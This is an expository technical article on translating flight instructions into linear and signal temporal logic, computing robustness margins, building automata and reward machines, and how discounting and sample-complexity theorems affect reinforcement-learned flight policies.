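# Temporal-Logic Specifications for Pilot and Mission Constraints on Learned Flight Policies

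## How a flight instruction becomes a temporal-logic formula

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must always hold, what must eventually happen, in what order and by when. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) adapted a logic of tenses to check computer programs, and engineers have since applied the idea to robots and aircraft. In flight, a formula starts as an instruction from a pilot or mission planner, such as "stay out of area R until cleared, and reach holding point H within 600 seconds". Written as a formula, the instruction has exactly one meaning, and a computer can check whether any recorded or simulated flight satisfies it.

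This matters most when the aircraft flies under a learned policy, which is a controller, usually a neural network, trained to map the aircraft's observations to actions. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. An operator could constrain such a policy by retraining it or adjusting the reward, but both are awkward. Airspace can close an hour before departure, which leaves little time to retrain and retest a flight controller. A constraint written into the reward as a penalty can also be outweighed by other rewards. Suppose training gives 100 points for reaching H on time and deducts 1 point for every second inside R. If the only route that arrives in time crosses R for 60 seconds, crossing scores 40 points and staying out scores 0, so the highest-scoring policy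 crosses R. An engineer can raise the penalty until staying out scores higher, but the penalty required changes with the map.

A reward based only on the aircraft's current position also cannot express "until cleared". An aircraft inside R at second 300 is legal if clearance came at second 240 and illegal if it never came, though its position is the same. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, call a reward non-Markovian when it depends on the history as well as the current state. In their example, an agent in a small grid world earns a point for reaching an office only if it has visited a coffee machine first. A temporal-logic formula describes whole histories, and software can turn it into a finite-state machine (an automaton) that records the part of the history that matters.

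### Traces and propositions

A trace is the record over time of an aircraft's states, or of which statements about them were true, on one flight or simulated run. The statements are propositions, each one a yes-or-no claim about the current state. The example needs three of them:

- r: the aircraft is inside area R
- c: a controller has cleared the aircraft into R
- h: the aircraft is at holding point H

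The labelling function is the rule or sensor process that determines which propositions are true in a given state. As Parac and colleagues define it, the function takes a state, the action and the state that followed, and returns the set of propositions that hold. This turns a flight into a sequence of sets, such as {}, {}, {c}, {c, r}, {c, h}, and the formula is evaluated only on that sequence.

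Real observations arrive at irregular intervals, so a trace often needs timestamps as well. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, which checks radio instructions against radar. A controller tells flight AZA545 to descend to flight level 120 (roughly 12,000 feet). The crew reads the instruction back eight seconds later, and at 20 seconds surveillance shows the aircraft descending. The trace has three entries, at 0, 8 and 20 seconds. Without the timestamps, it would show that the crew complied but not how quickly.

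### Linear temporal logic, and two meanings of "until"

Linear temporal logic (LTL) works on the order of entries in a trace. Its formulas follow a short grammar:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any proposition, ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and". "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) follow from these in the usual way. X φ ("next") holds at a position if φ holds at the position after it. φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at a position if ψ holds there or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one. The other common operators are abbreviations:

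- F φ, "eventually", is true U φ: φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ, "always", is ¬F¬φ: φ holds now and at every later position.
- φ W ψ, "weak until", is (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ: φ holds until ψ does, or else φ holds for good.

The obvious translation of "stay out of R until cleared", ¬r U c, is wrong because "until" in LTL requires the clearance to come eventually, and the English instruction does not. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues) explains "p until q" as meaning that p stays true until q is true, "and q must eventually be true". A flight that is never cleared therefore violates ¬r U c, even if the aircraft stays out of R throughout.

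| Flight | ¬r U c | ¬r W c |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance at 240 s, enters R at 300 s | holds | holds |
| No clearance, never enters R, reaches H at 500 s | fails | holds |
| No clearance, enters R at 300 s | fails | fails |

In the middle flight, the aircraft did everything the pilot asked, but the strong formula still fails because the controller never gave clearance, which no flight policy can control. The pilot meant "stay out unless cleared", which is written ¬r W c.

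Luvini and colleagues use the weak form for every rule of the type "no action before authorisation", for the same reason. One of their test cases is Comair flight 5191, which in 2006 had clearance to taxi to runway 22 at Lexington but took off from the shorter, unlit runway 26. The crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board. With weak until, the formula "not on runway 26 until authorised for runway 26" fails on that trace when the aircraft enters the runway. Strong until would also have failed there, but an alarm based on it would be useless because it would have failed for every other aircraft at the airport that nobody authorised for runway 26, including those parked at the gate.

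Weak until permanently stops restricting entry after the first clearance. If the controller clears the aircraft at 240 seconds and withdraws the clearance at 260, ¬r W c no longer forbids entry at 300. Where clearances can lapse, the better formula is G (r → c), with c now meaning "a clearance is in force at this moment". Webster and colleagues use this form for their taxi rule, which requires that the aircraft always have taxi clearance while it is taxiing. If clearances never lapse, so that c stays true once it becomes true, the two formulas give the same result on every trace.

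That leaves the 600 seconds. LTL has no clock, and Pnueli deliberately set aside the question of whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. One can get round this by adding a proposition d, "no more than 600 seconds have passed since the start". The whole instruction is then

(¬r W c) ∧ F (h ∧ d)

This formula works well for many purposes, but it is true both for an aircraft that passed two metres from R and for one that stayed ten kilometres away.

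### Signal temporal logic and the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces bare propositions with numerical thresholds and puts time windows on the operators. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) defines the smallest formula as x ≥ 0, where x is a quantity that varies over the flight, and gives every until operator a time interval. F≤600 φ means that φ holds at some moment in the next 600 seconds, and G≤600 φ means that it holds throughout them. A window can also start later in the task, as in an example from *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023), where a robot must keep away from an obstacle for 100 time steps and be at its goal at some point during the last ten.

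For the flight instruction, let dR be the aircraft's distance in metres from the edge of R, positive outside and negative inside, and let dH be its distance from H. Someone must also decide what "reach" means. Say that passing within 500 metres counts. The grammar has no weak until, so the formula writes it out:

( G≤600 (dR ≥ 0) ∨ ((dR ≥ 0) U≤600 c) ) ∧ F≤600 (500 − dH ≥ 0)

In words, the formula requires the aircraft to stay outside R either for the full 600 seconds or until clearance arrives, and to be within 500 metres of H at some moment during those 600 seconds. The keep-out requirement ends with the window, so a longer flight needs a longer window for that part. Donzé and colleagues define until so that the first condition must still hold at the moment the second is met, which means the aircraft must still be outside R at the instant of clearance. The LTL version above lets it enter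 at that instant. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define three variants of until that differ on such points. The choice hardly matters for this instruction, but it can cause two software tools to give different results for the same formula.

Thresholds let us measure how well a flight met the formula, as well as whether it did. Fainekos and Pappas motivate this with two signals that both satisfy the rule "after dropping below −10, rise above 10 within two time units". One clears both levels comfortably, while the other only just reaches them and fails with a little added noise. Their measure, robustness, is a signed number that is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it. Its magnitude is larger the further the trace is from switching between satisfying and violating the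 formula. A computer calculates robustness by starting with the innermost parts of the formula and working outwards.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | the value of x at t |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| G≤b φ | the lowest robustness of φ between t and t + b |
| F≤b φ | the highest robustness of φ between t and t + b |
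| φ U≤b ψ | for each possible switching time s between t and t + b, the smaller of ψ's robustness at s and φ's lowest robustness between t and s; then the highest of these results |

Clearance is yes-or-no and has no natural distance. Donzé and colleagues give "true" the greatest value on the scale and "false" the least, so c is plus infinity while the clearance is in force and minus infinity before it is given.

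Suppose a flight receives clearance at 240 seconds. Before that, the aircraft gets no closer to R than 120 metres, and at some point before 600 seconds it passes 350 metres from H. In the until, any switching time before 240 seconds gives minus infinity because c is false. At 240 seconds, c gives plus infinity and the lowest dR so far is 120, so the result is the smaller value, 120. Later switching times and the "outside throughout" alternative cannot exceed 120, because the lowest distance over a longer stretch is never higher. The keep-out part therefore scores 120, and the deadline part scores 500 − 350 = 150. The "and" joining the two parts takes the smaller number, so the robustness of the flight is 120.

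If the aircraft instead clips the corner of R to a depth of 10 metres before clearance, and the rest of the flight is unchanged, the lowest dR up to 240 seconds becomes −10. Both alternatives of the keep-out part are then at −10 or below. The minimum of −10 and 150 is −10, so the flight violates the formula by 10 metres despite its good arrival at H.

The same arithmetic distinguishes strong until from weak until. If the first flight has no clearance and the aircraft stays at least 120 metres from R for the whole 600 seconds, the score is minus infinity under strong until and 120 under weak until.

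Donzé and colleagues state two theorems about robustness. First, a trace with positive robustness satisfies the formula and one with negative robustness does not, while zero robustness leaves the question open. Second, if a trace satisfies the formula with robustness 120, every other trace that differs from it by less than 120 at each moment also satisfies the formula. In the example, a sideways shift of less than 120 metres changes dR and dH by less than 120 metres each, so any flight inside that corridor, with clearance at the same time, is also legal. Rodionova, Pant and colleagues (2020) use the corridor directly in *Learning-to-Fly*. They give each of two drones a mission close to this one, with a goal to reach within six seconds and an unsafe zone to avoid, and draw a "robustness tube" around each planned path. When the two paths conflict, each drone can move as far as the edge of its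 own tube and still complete its mission.

The number 120 measures only distance, though, so it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose the aircraft was 120 metres from R and closing at 60 metres per second when the clearance came. It crossed the boundary legally two seconds later. Had the clearance come five seconds later, the same path would have been a violation, and the number does not reflect that. Donzé and colleagues mention earlier work of their own that also defines robustness in time. The number also leaves out duration, since a brief clip of the corner and a three-minute transit at the same depth both score −10. Finally, the minimum compares values in whatever units the formula uses, so if it combines distances in metres with an altitude floor in feet, someone must choose how to scale one against the other.

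The score also depends on how the region is written as a formula. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, build no-fly zones for drones from linear inequalities, which generally suit planning software. An aircraft is then outside a rectangle if it is beyond at least one of the four sides, and the robustness is the largest of its distances beyond the four sides. An aircraft 120 metres east and 90 metres north of the north-east corner is 150 metres away in a straight line, but this formula scores it 120. The error is on the cautious side, and Fainekos and Pappas prove that the calculated score never overstates how much disturbance a trace can tolerate.

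### What a finite recording can break

Theorists sort requirements by whether a finite recording can refute them. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) call a requirement a safety property if every violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired by anything that follows. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of events. The formula ¬r W c is a safety property because once the aircraft has entered R without clearance, nothing it does later undoes the violation. F h without a deadline is a liveness property because an aircraft that has not yet reached H may still reach it later, however long it has been flying.

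Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement combines a safety property and a liveness property, and they use until as an illustration. In our example, ¬r U c splits into ¬r W c, a safety property, and F c ("clearance eventually comes"), a liveness property. The mistranslation above therefore adds a liveness requirement that the pilot never asked for and that the controller would have to fulfil.

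Adding a deadline changes how a requirement is classified. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observes that "something good will happen eventually" is liveness, whereas "something good will happen within a certain time" behaves much more like safety. Once 601 seconds have passed without a visit to H, no later visit can satisfy the requirement. Henzinger makes this precise by defining safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. If time keeps advancing, a finite recording can therefore show a violation of any part of the example instruction.

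Counting unfinished runs and violations together as "failures" mixes slowness with rule-breaking. Scher and colleagues give a rule for how long a trace must be before its robustness is meaningful, and the example needs 601 samples at one sample per second. If a simulator stops a run at 400 seconds with the aircraft still on its way, the run has neither met nor violated the deadline. But a run that entered R at 100 seconds without clearance is a violation, whatever would have happened in the remaining 500 seconds.

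Deadlines also differ from keep-out areas in that they can become impossible to meet before the formula is violated. The definition of a safety property allows any continuation, including ones no aircraft could fly. An aircraft 40 kilometres from H with 200 seconds left and a top speed of 100 metres per second cannot arrive in time, but the formula is not violated until the time runs out. Detecting the failure earlier requires a model of the aircraft.

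### Which instructions survive translation

Instructions about places, heights, order and time go over well.

| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
| Stay at or above 1,000 feet | G (altitude − 1000 ≥ 0) |
| Keep out of R for the whole flight | G ¬r |
| Do not enter R without clearance | ¬r W c |
| Overfly A, then B | (¬b U a) ∧ F b |
| Reach H within 600 seconds | F≤600 h |
| Start down within 30 seconds of any descent instruction | G (instructed → F≤30 descending) |

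Strong until is correct in the fourth row because the pilot requires the aircraft to reach A. Luvini and colleagues call the pattern in the last row bounded response. Flight AZA545, which began its descent at 20 seconds, passes with a limit of 30 seconds and would fail with a limit of 15.

Actual flight rules are harder to formalise. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes the Rules of the Air as about 15,000 words long and ambiguous in parts, and concludes that formalising all of them would not be practically feasible. Single sentences can still be formalised. For example, the rule that an aircraft near an aerodrome makes all turns to the left "unless told otherwise" has the same logical structure as the clearance rule.

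Webster and colleagues made the fullest attempt in aviation. They wrote 23 properties for an unmanned aircraft and checked its decision-making program against them by model checking, an exhaustive search through a program's possible runs. They print the original sentence, the formula and a justification side by side, so a reader can see what each translation loses. One rule forbids flying closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. Their first formula for it requires that if the detection sensor raises its 500-foot alert in flight, the aircraft eventually switches to its avoidance mode. An aircraft that passed 50 feet from a crane and switched modes a minute later could satisfy this formula. Their second version requires that the computed separation never be less than 500 feet. This is much closer to the rule, but it needed a physical model of the encounter, and theirs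 covers a single intruder aircraft approaching head-on. Neither version includes the rule's exception for flights with written permission.

Vaguer rules lose more of their meaning when translated into formulas. One rule obliges the commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. Webster and colleagues give it the same formula as the rule about turning right when two aircraft meet head-on, arguing that this program has no other measure available. "Pay attention to instructions from air traffic control" becomes a requirement that the program keep querying its radio subsystem forever. A program could meet that requirement and still ignore every instruction it received. Webster and colleagues defend these choices openly in their notes, but the model checker verified only the substitute requirements, not the original rules.

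"Expedite" fails in a milder way. It means "faster than usual" but gives no figure, so someone must supply a descent rate or a deadline, and the formula then enforces that person's guess. For "use good judgement", I doubt there is even a figure to guess. Webster and colleagues interviewed experts about airmanship, the unwritten competence that pilots expect of one another, and note that the safest course is sometimes to break a written rule on purpose. A formula can list the exceptions its author foresaw, but pilots need judgement to handle the others.

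Instructions can also conflict. In the last minute before two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002, killing all 71 people on board, one crew had a standing instruction from a controller to descend and an advisory from its collision-avoidance system to climb. International procedures give the advisory precedence. As Luvini and colleagues make clear, a formula for "follow the controller's instructions" that omits this exception would require a crew to follow the wrong instruction when a collision is imminent.

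Even the seemingly complete example instruction leaves out details that had to be specified in the formula, such as whether the 600 seconds run from take-off or from the moment of speaking, and whether R has a ceiling. Ping and colleagues describe a basic tension between the looseness of natural language and the strictness required for flight near buildings and people. Some of that looseness is useful because pilots and controllers fill in the details from shared practice, but a translator without that practice has to ask or guess.

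### The labels underneath

All of this assumes that r, c and h are true whenever the labelling function labels them true. Webster and colleagues state that they assume accurate sensors, and most of the field makes the same assumption less openly.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) reports that the vast majority of earlier work on LTL and similar task descriptions in deep reinforcement learning does not account for errors in the labelling function. It also cites experiments by Nodari and Cerutti in which existing algorithms were brittle when the labels were noisy.

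Robustness offers some protection against navigation error for the parts of a formula that concern position. If the navigation system is wrong by at most 15 metres, the corridor theorem implies that a flight with a measured robustness of 120 satisfied the formula. The flight with the 10-metre incursion may not have violated the formula, because an error of 15 metres could have produced the whole violation.

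Clearance has no such margin, and weak until makes this worse because a single false report of clearance lifts the restriction permanently. Suppose the labelling function updates once a second, and each update has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely reporting clearance. Over the 240 seconds before the real clearance, the chance of at least one false report, which would open area R too early, is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 21 per cent.

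Luvini and colleagues tested their monitoring logic on 1,495 synthetic situations, and it returned the expected verdict every time. They also tested the complete system, which must first transcribe speech and match it to the right aircraft, on real radio traffic. It reached an F1 score of 0.85 against violations that human annotators had marked. (F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of violations found, and 1 is perfect.) The two tests used different material, so the gap between their results doesn't measure labelling error exactly, but it most likely arises in the step that turns sound and radar into propositions.

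One response is to treat labels as uncertain. In Parac and colleagues' method, the agent keeps a probability for each event, updates it from the sensor's output, and carries that uncertainty into its estimate of how far the task has progressed. In their simulated tasks, agents with noisy labels did about as well as agents that had a hand-written description of the task. A simpler precaution is possible in aviation because crews read clearances back. The labelling function can wait to make c true until it has detected both the controller's words and a matching readback.

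## Turning a formula into an automaton and a reward

A whole flight either satisfies a temporal-logic formula or violates it, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward at every step. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how most researchers derive those rewards from a formula. Software translates the formula into an automaton that accepts the traces satisfying it, then combines the automaton with the aircraft to form one larger decision problem, called the product process. It attaches rewards to that process so that a high total roughly corresponds to acceptance, and a standard learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total. The translation and combination are exact, but the reward is often only an approximation, and much of the theory concerns how much error this can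 introduce into training.

### An automaton with five states

An automaton reads a trace one set of propositions at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and on the set it has just read. The untimed part of the running example, (¬r W c) ∧ F h, needs five states:

| State | What has happened so far | Moves | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | no clearance, H not reached | c and h: to done; c without h: to cleared; r without c: to broken; h with neither c nor r: to at H uncleared | no |
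| Cleared | clearance came, H not reached | h: to done | no |
| At H uncleared | H reached, no clearance | c: to done; r without c: to broken | yes |
| Done | clearance came, H reached | none | yes |
| Broken | entered R without clearance | none | no |

If no listed move applies, the automaton stays where it is.

On the trace {}, {}, {c}, {c, r}, {c, h}, the automaton stays in waiting through the two empty sets and moves to cleared on {c}. At {c, r} the aircraft is inside R, but r triggers no move from cleared, so the automaton stays there. The last set moves it to done, where it remains.

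On the sequence {}, {h}, {}, {r}, the automaton goes from "waiting" to "at H uncleared", stays there for a step, and then moves to "broken". The flight fails even though the automaton spent two steps in an accepting state, because reaching H does not lift the restriction on R.

The state "at H uncleared" is accepting because weak until does not require clearance ever to be given. Under strong until, the automaton would have the same five states and transitions, but only "done" would be accepting.

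The 600-second limit requires a clock. An automaton that counted the seconds would need a separate copy of the "waiting" and "cleared" states for every second, or about 1,200 states. It is simpler to keep the time in the aircraft's state and count a visit to H only while d ("no more than 600 seconds have passed") is true. The automaton then keeps its five states, but the policy must observe the clock.

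### Acceptance on endless runs

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, so a run has no final state for the automaton to check. The automaton therefore uses Büchi acceptance, accepting a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. In the example, a run is accepted if it stays forever in *done* or in *at H uncleared*. The rule matters more for a patrol instruction such as "keep visiting A and B", written G F a ∧ G F b, which no finite number of visits can satisfy.

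Some formulas, such as F G h ("eventually settle at H and stay there"), also need a nondeterministic automaton. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give a three-state automaton for a formula of this form. In the first state, the aircraft may enter and leave H freely. At any moment the automaton can jump to the second state, which is accepting, without reading any propositions. After the jump, the first step away from H sends the automaton to the third state, which it never leaves.

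An ordinary nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance, and that sequence can be picked after seeing the whole trace. A policy must act before it knows what the wind will do, so it doesn't benefit from a choice that would have worked but that it didn't make.

One remedy is to remove the choices by translating the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023) explain in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* that the size of such an automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Its acceptance rule is also harder to turn into a reward, because a run must visit some states infinitely often and others only finitely often.

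They instead use a limit-deterministic automaton, which has two parts, with all the accepting states in the second. Once a run enters the second part, it cannot leave, and the propositions determine every move there. The only choices are the jumps from the first part to the second, and the learning algorithm treats each jump as an extra action for the policy. For F G h, the policy therefore learns when to commit to staying at H as well as how to fly there. For formulas with no "until" inside an "always", the automaton is at most singly exponential in size. For the rest of LTL, it is about as large as the Rabin automaton. The five-state automaton above needs no jumps because its moves are already deterministic.

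### Pairing the automaton with the aircraft

Researchers usually model the aircraft and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A state of the product process is a pair (s, q), where s is the aircraft's state and q is the automaton's. One step works as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action a on the basis of both s and q.
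2. The aircraft moves to a new state s′ with the same probability as before.
3. The labelling function determines which propositions are true in s′.
4. The automaton reads them and moves from q to q′.

For the aircraft inside R at second 300, q is cleared if it received clearance and broken if it did not. A reward can now depend only on the current pair, as standard learning algorithms require.

Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that the program needs only the current automaton state and the latest propositions, so it doesn't have to build the whole product process in memory. For problems with continuous states, they train a separate neural network for each automaton state, which would mean up to five networks here.

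The policy needs the automaton state q in flight as well as in training, so the labelling function becomes part of the flight controller. If the labelling function falsely reports clearance, q moves to cleared, and even a perfectly trained policy will then fly through R if that is the best route to H.

### A reward for reaching accepting states

In the scheme of Hasanbeig and colleagues, a step earns a fixed positive reward if it ends in an accepting state that the run currently needs, and no reward otherwise. When a task has several goals, the states that are needed change during the run. For the patrol, the automaton has one set of accepting states for A and another for B. After a visit to A, the program gives no more reward for A until the aircraft has visited B, so the aircraft cannot keep collecting reward by circling A.

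The running example has only one accepting set, and each step spent in the done state or at H while uncleared earns the reward. If the aircraft enters R illegally, the automaton moves to the broken state and the reward stops for good. The only penalty is the lost future reward, and nobody has to choose its size by hand.

Under this scheme, an aircraft that never reaches H earns zero, and so does one that enters R without clearance before reaching H, because both have failed the formula. If the aircraft cannot reach H, training gives the policy no reason to stay out of R, although any pilot would rather be late than enter closed airspace.

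A reward machine gives the designer more freedom because it is an automaton that outputs a number on each move instead of accepting or rejecting the whole run. Alur and colleagues define it by its states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states and a reward function for each state. The coffee-then-office task of Parac and colleagues needs one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee". For the flight instruction, a designer could assign +1 for arriving at H legally, −1 for entering R illegally and 0 for never arriving. These rewards distinguish a violation from an unfinished flight, but the highest-scoring policy may no longer be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

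Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that for some discount factor close enough to 1, a policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The learning algorithm needs correct labels but no model of the aircraft. An earlier version of the paper, *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019), limits the convergence guarantee to problems with finitely many states and offers only experimental evidence for continuous ones. The 2023 version notes that convergence guarantees for neural networks are poorly developed. A learned flight policy is nearly always a neural network acting on continuous states, so the theorem provides a sensible training objective but does not guarantee that training has achieved it.

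The reward is also specific to one formula. A new formula requires a new automaton and normally new training, unless the policy learned to take formulas as input.

### How discounting can favour the riskier route

Most learning algorithms multiply a reward that arrives after n steps by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This keeps endless sums finite, but it also penalizes delay even when delay doesn't affect whether the instruction is satisfied.

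Suppose the policy acts every five seconds and can take one of two routes to H. The short route passes close to R and succeeds with probability 0.90 in 10 steps, or 50 seconds. The long route stays well away from R and succeeds with probability 0.99 in 100 steps, or 500 seconds. Both meet the 600-second limit, so the pilot would prefer the long route. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on success, the expected discounted reward is 0.90 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.81 for the short route and 0.99 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.36 for the long one. Even perfect training will therefore choose the short route, which fails ten times as often.

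Raising γ above about 0.9989 reverses the ranking in this case. If the same policy acted ten times a second, the routes would take 500 and 5,000 steps, and γ would have to exceed 0.99997. The required γ depends on the lengths and risks of the available routes, which nobody knows before training.

A higher discount factor can even make matters worse when a task gives reward repeatedly. Voloshin and colleagues compare two actions, A and B. A always leads to an accepting state that the run revisits every second step. B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the run revisits on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. A is the right choice because it satisfies the formula with probability 1. Under ordinary discounting, however, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so B scores higher whenever α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 that threshold is about 0.503, so B would score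 higher even if it failed four times in ten. The threshold falls towards one half as γ approaches 1.

Alur and colleagues note that a fixed reward for accepting states does not always select the best policy if the discount factor must be below 1 everywhere. Making the discount depend on the state fixes this. Voloshin and colleagues apply γ only at visits to accepting states and leave the time between visits undiscounted, a rule they call eventual discounting. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest essentially the same rule, and their theorem requires something like it.

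*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses two discount factors, β in accepting states and a larger γ elsewhere, and gives a reward of 1 − β on each accepting step. If both factors approach 1, and γ approaches it much faster, the expected score approaches the probability of satisfying the formula. The table applies the three rules to the two routes. The two-factor column uses β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, and the scores are scaled so that certain, immediate success is worth 1.

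| Route | Satisfaction probability | Ordinary discount, 0.99 | Two factors | Eventual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Long, 100 steps | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Under eventual discounting, an aircraft that breaks the instruction can still score almost as well as one that complies. Suppose it reaches H without clearance, earns the reward in the state "at H uncleared" for 300 steps and then enters R illegally. If full compliance scores 1, this aircraft scores 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95 with γ = 0.99, but 0.03 with γ = 0.9999.

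Voloshin and colleagues prove a bound on this effect. The satisfaction probability of the policy they obtain falls short of the best possible by at most 2 log(1/γ) × O, where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that ultimately fail. If O is 300, the shortfall is at most 0.06 with γ = 0.9999. With γ = 0.99 the bound is about 6, which is uninformative because probabilities cannot exceed 1. In practice O is unknown, so a designer can use the bound to see that γ should be closer to 1, but not to work out how close.

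When waiting is not discounted, the policy no longer earns more reward by arriving sooner, so an operator who cares about arrival time must put a deadline in the formula.

### What the negative theorems rule out

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward can avoid this tuning, even for an instruction as simple as "eventually reach H". For any reward and any fixed discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which the highest-scoring policy is not the one most likely to reach H. In the proof, the reliable route is so slow that discounting cancels its advantage, much as in the example of the two routes. The result holds even if the reward depends on the entire history of the flight, so adding states to the reward machine does not help.

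Scoring a run by its long-run average reward per step avoids this problem, since a delay at the start doesn't affect the average over an infinite run. Alur and colleagues show that average rewards work for "eventually reach" and "always avoid". They also show that no single reward machine built from the formula alone works in every environment for "visit b infinitely often". This is because a policy can satisfy the formula with very rare visits, and an average gives those visits almost no weight.

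They left open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could work for all of LTL. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that it can if it has memory. They also gave a learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in the limit, but their result doesn't guarantee how good the policy will be after a finite amount of training.

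Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, examine what can be guaranteed after a finite amount of training. They require an algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − δ, finds a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every environment. They prove that such an algorithm exists for a formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds.

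The argument uses two worlds in which the agent starts in a state with two actions. In the first world, one action reaches the goal with probability p per attempt, the other reaches a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second world swaps the actions. An agent that always picks the right action eventually reaches the goal, however small p is, and one that always picks the wrong action never does. Until the agent has seen one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which world it is in.

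From this, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a near-best policy, N must be at least 1,609 when p is one in a thousand, and at least about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on these worlds, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. The worlds are tiny and built to be hard, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but does not show how often real tasks behave this way.

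Keep-out rules have the same difficulty, and Alur and colleagues prove independently that no algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for safety formulas in general. In a flight version of their example, one holding pattern never drifts into R, and another does so with probability one in a million per lap. Over endless laps, the second pattern is certain to violate the rule, but a learner that simulates 100,000 laps of it still has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no incursion.

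Because such a tiny change in the environment can turn the best policy into the worst one, a nearly optimal training score does not guarantee a nearly optimal satisfaction probability under a broad class of conversions to discounted reward. Alur and colleagues show that this holds for every conversion that simulates at most one step of the original environment for each step of the new one, including the product process.

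The theorems rule out a guarantee made in advance for every possible environment, but a learned policy may still perform well, and extra knowledge can restore a guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and others that offers one if the user supplies the smallest transition probability in the environment. For an aircraft, that would mean knowing the probability of the rarest relevant gust or sensor fault. They also cite a method by Ashok and others that reports the best error bound it can reach within a time budget, though that bound can be 1, which is uninformative.

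### Why a time limit helps

A time limit caps how much a rare event can matter. If p is one in a million, 600 attempts with the right action reach the goal with probability about 0.0006, while the wrong action never reaches it. Choosing wrongly therefore lowers the probability of reaching the goal by about 0.06 percentage points, so a learner that has never seen the rare transition can ignore it and still be within one percentage point of the best policy. If p is large enough to matter within 600 steps, the transition will appear in a manageable number of samples.

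The running example qualifies only if every part of it has a time limit. The LTL version does not qualify, because ¬r W c forbids entry to R until clearance comes, even after the deadline for H. The STL version qualifies because both of its requirements end at 600 seconds.

For that version, the program can give an undiscounted reward at the end of the window: 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 if it is not. A policy's expected reward then equals its satisfaction probability, so the long route scores 0.99 and the short one 0.90. An aircraft that reached H and later entered R illegally scores 0.

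Yang and colleagues prove the positive half of their theorem with a similar construction, which turns the formula into a reward problem of fixed length. Existing algorithms can solve that problem with known sample bounds, but the bounds grow with the number of states, and including time in the product process adds states. The bounds also assume finitely many states, so although a deadline removes a fundamental obstacle, they give no guarantee for a neural network flying on continuous positions and speeds.

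### Finding a rare reward

A reward that arrives only at the end of a 600-step flight, or only in accepting states, is hard to find by trial and error. A policy that starts with random actions may need a great many flights to reach H legally, and until then every flight scores zero.

Voloshin and colleagues use each recorded flight as training data for several possible histories. The automaton is known in advance and its state does not affect the aircraft's motion, so the program can take a recorded step and work out what the automaton would have done from every other state. For example, if a step into R moved the automaton from waiting to broken, the program can work out that the same step would have been harmless from cleared. In their experiments, this improved learning in both discrete and continuous tasks.

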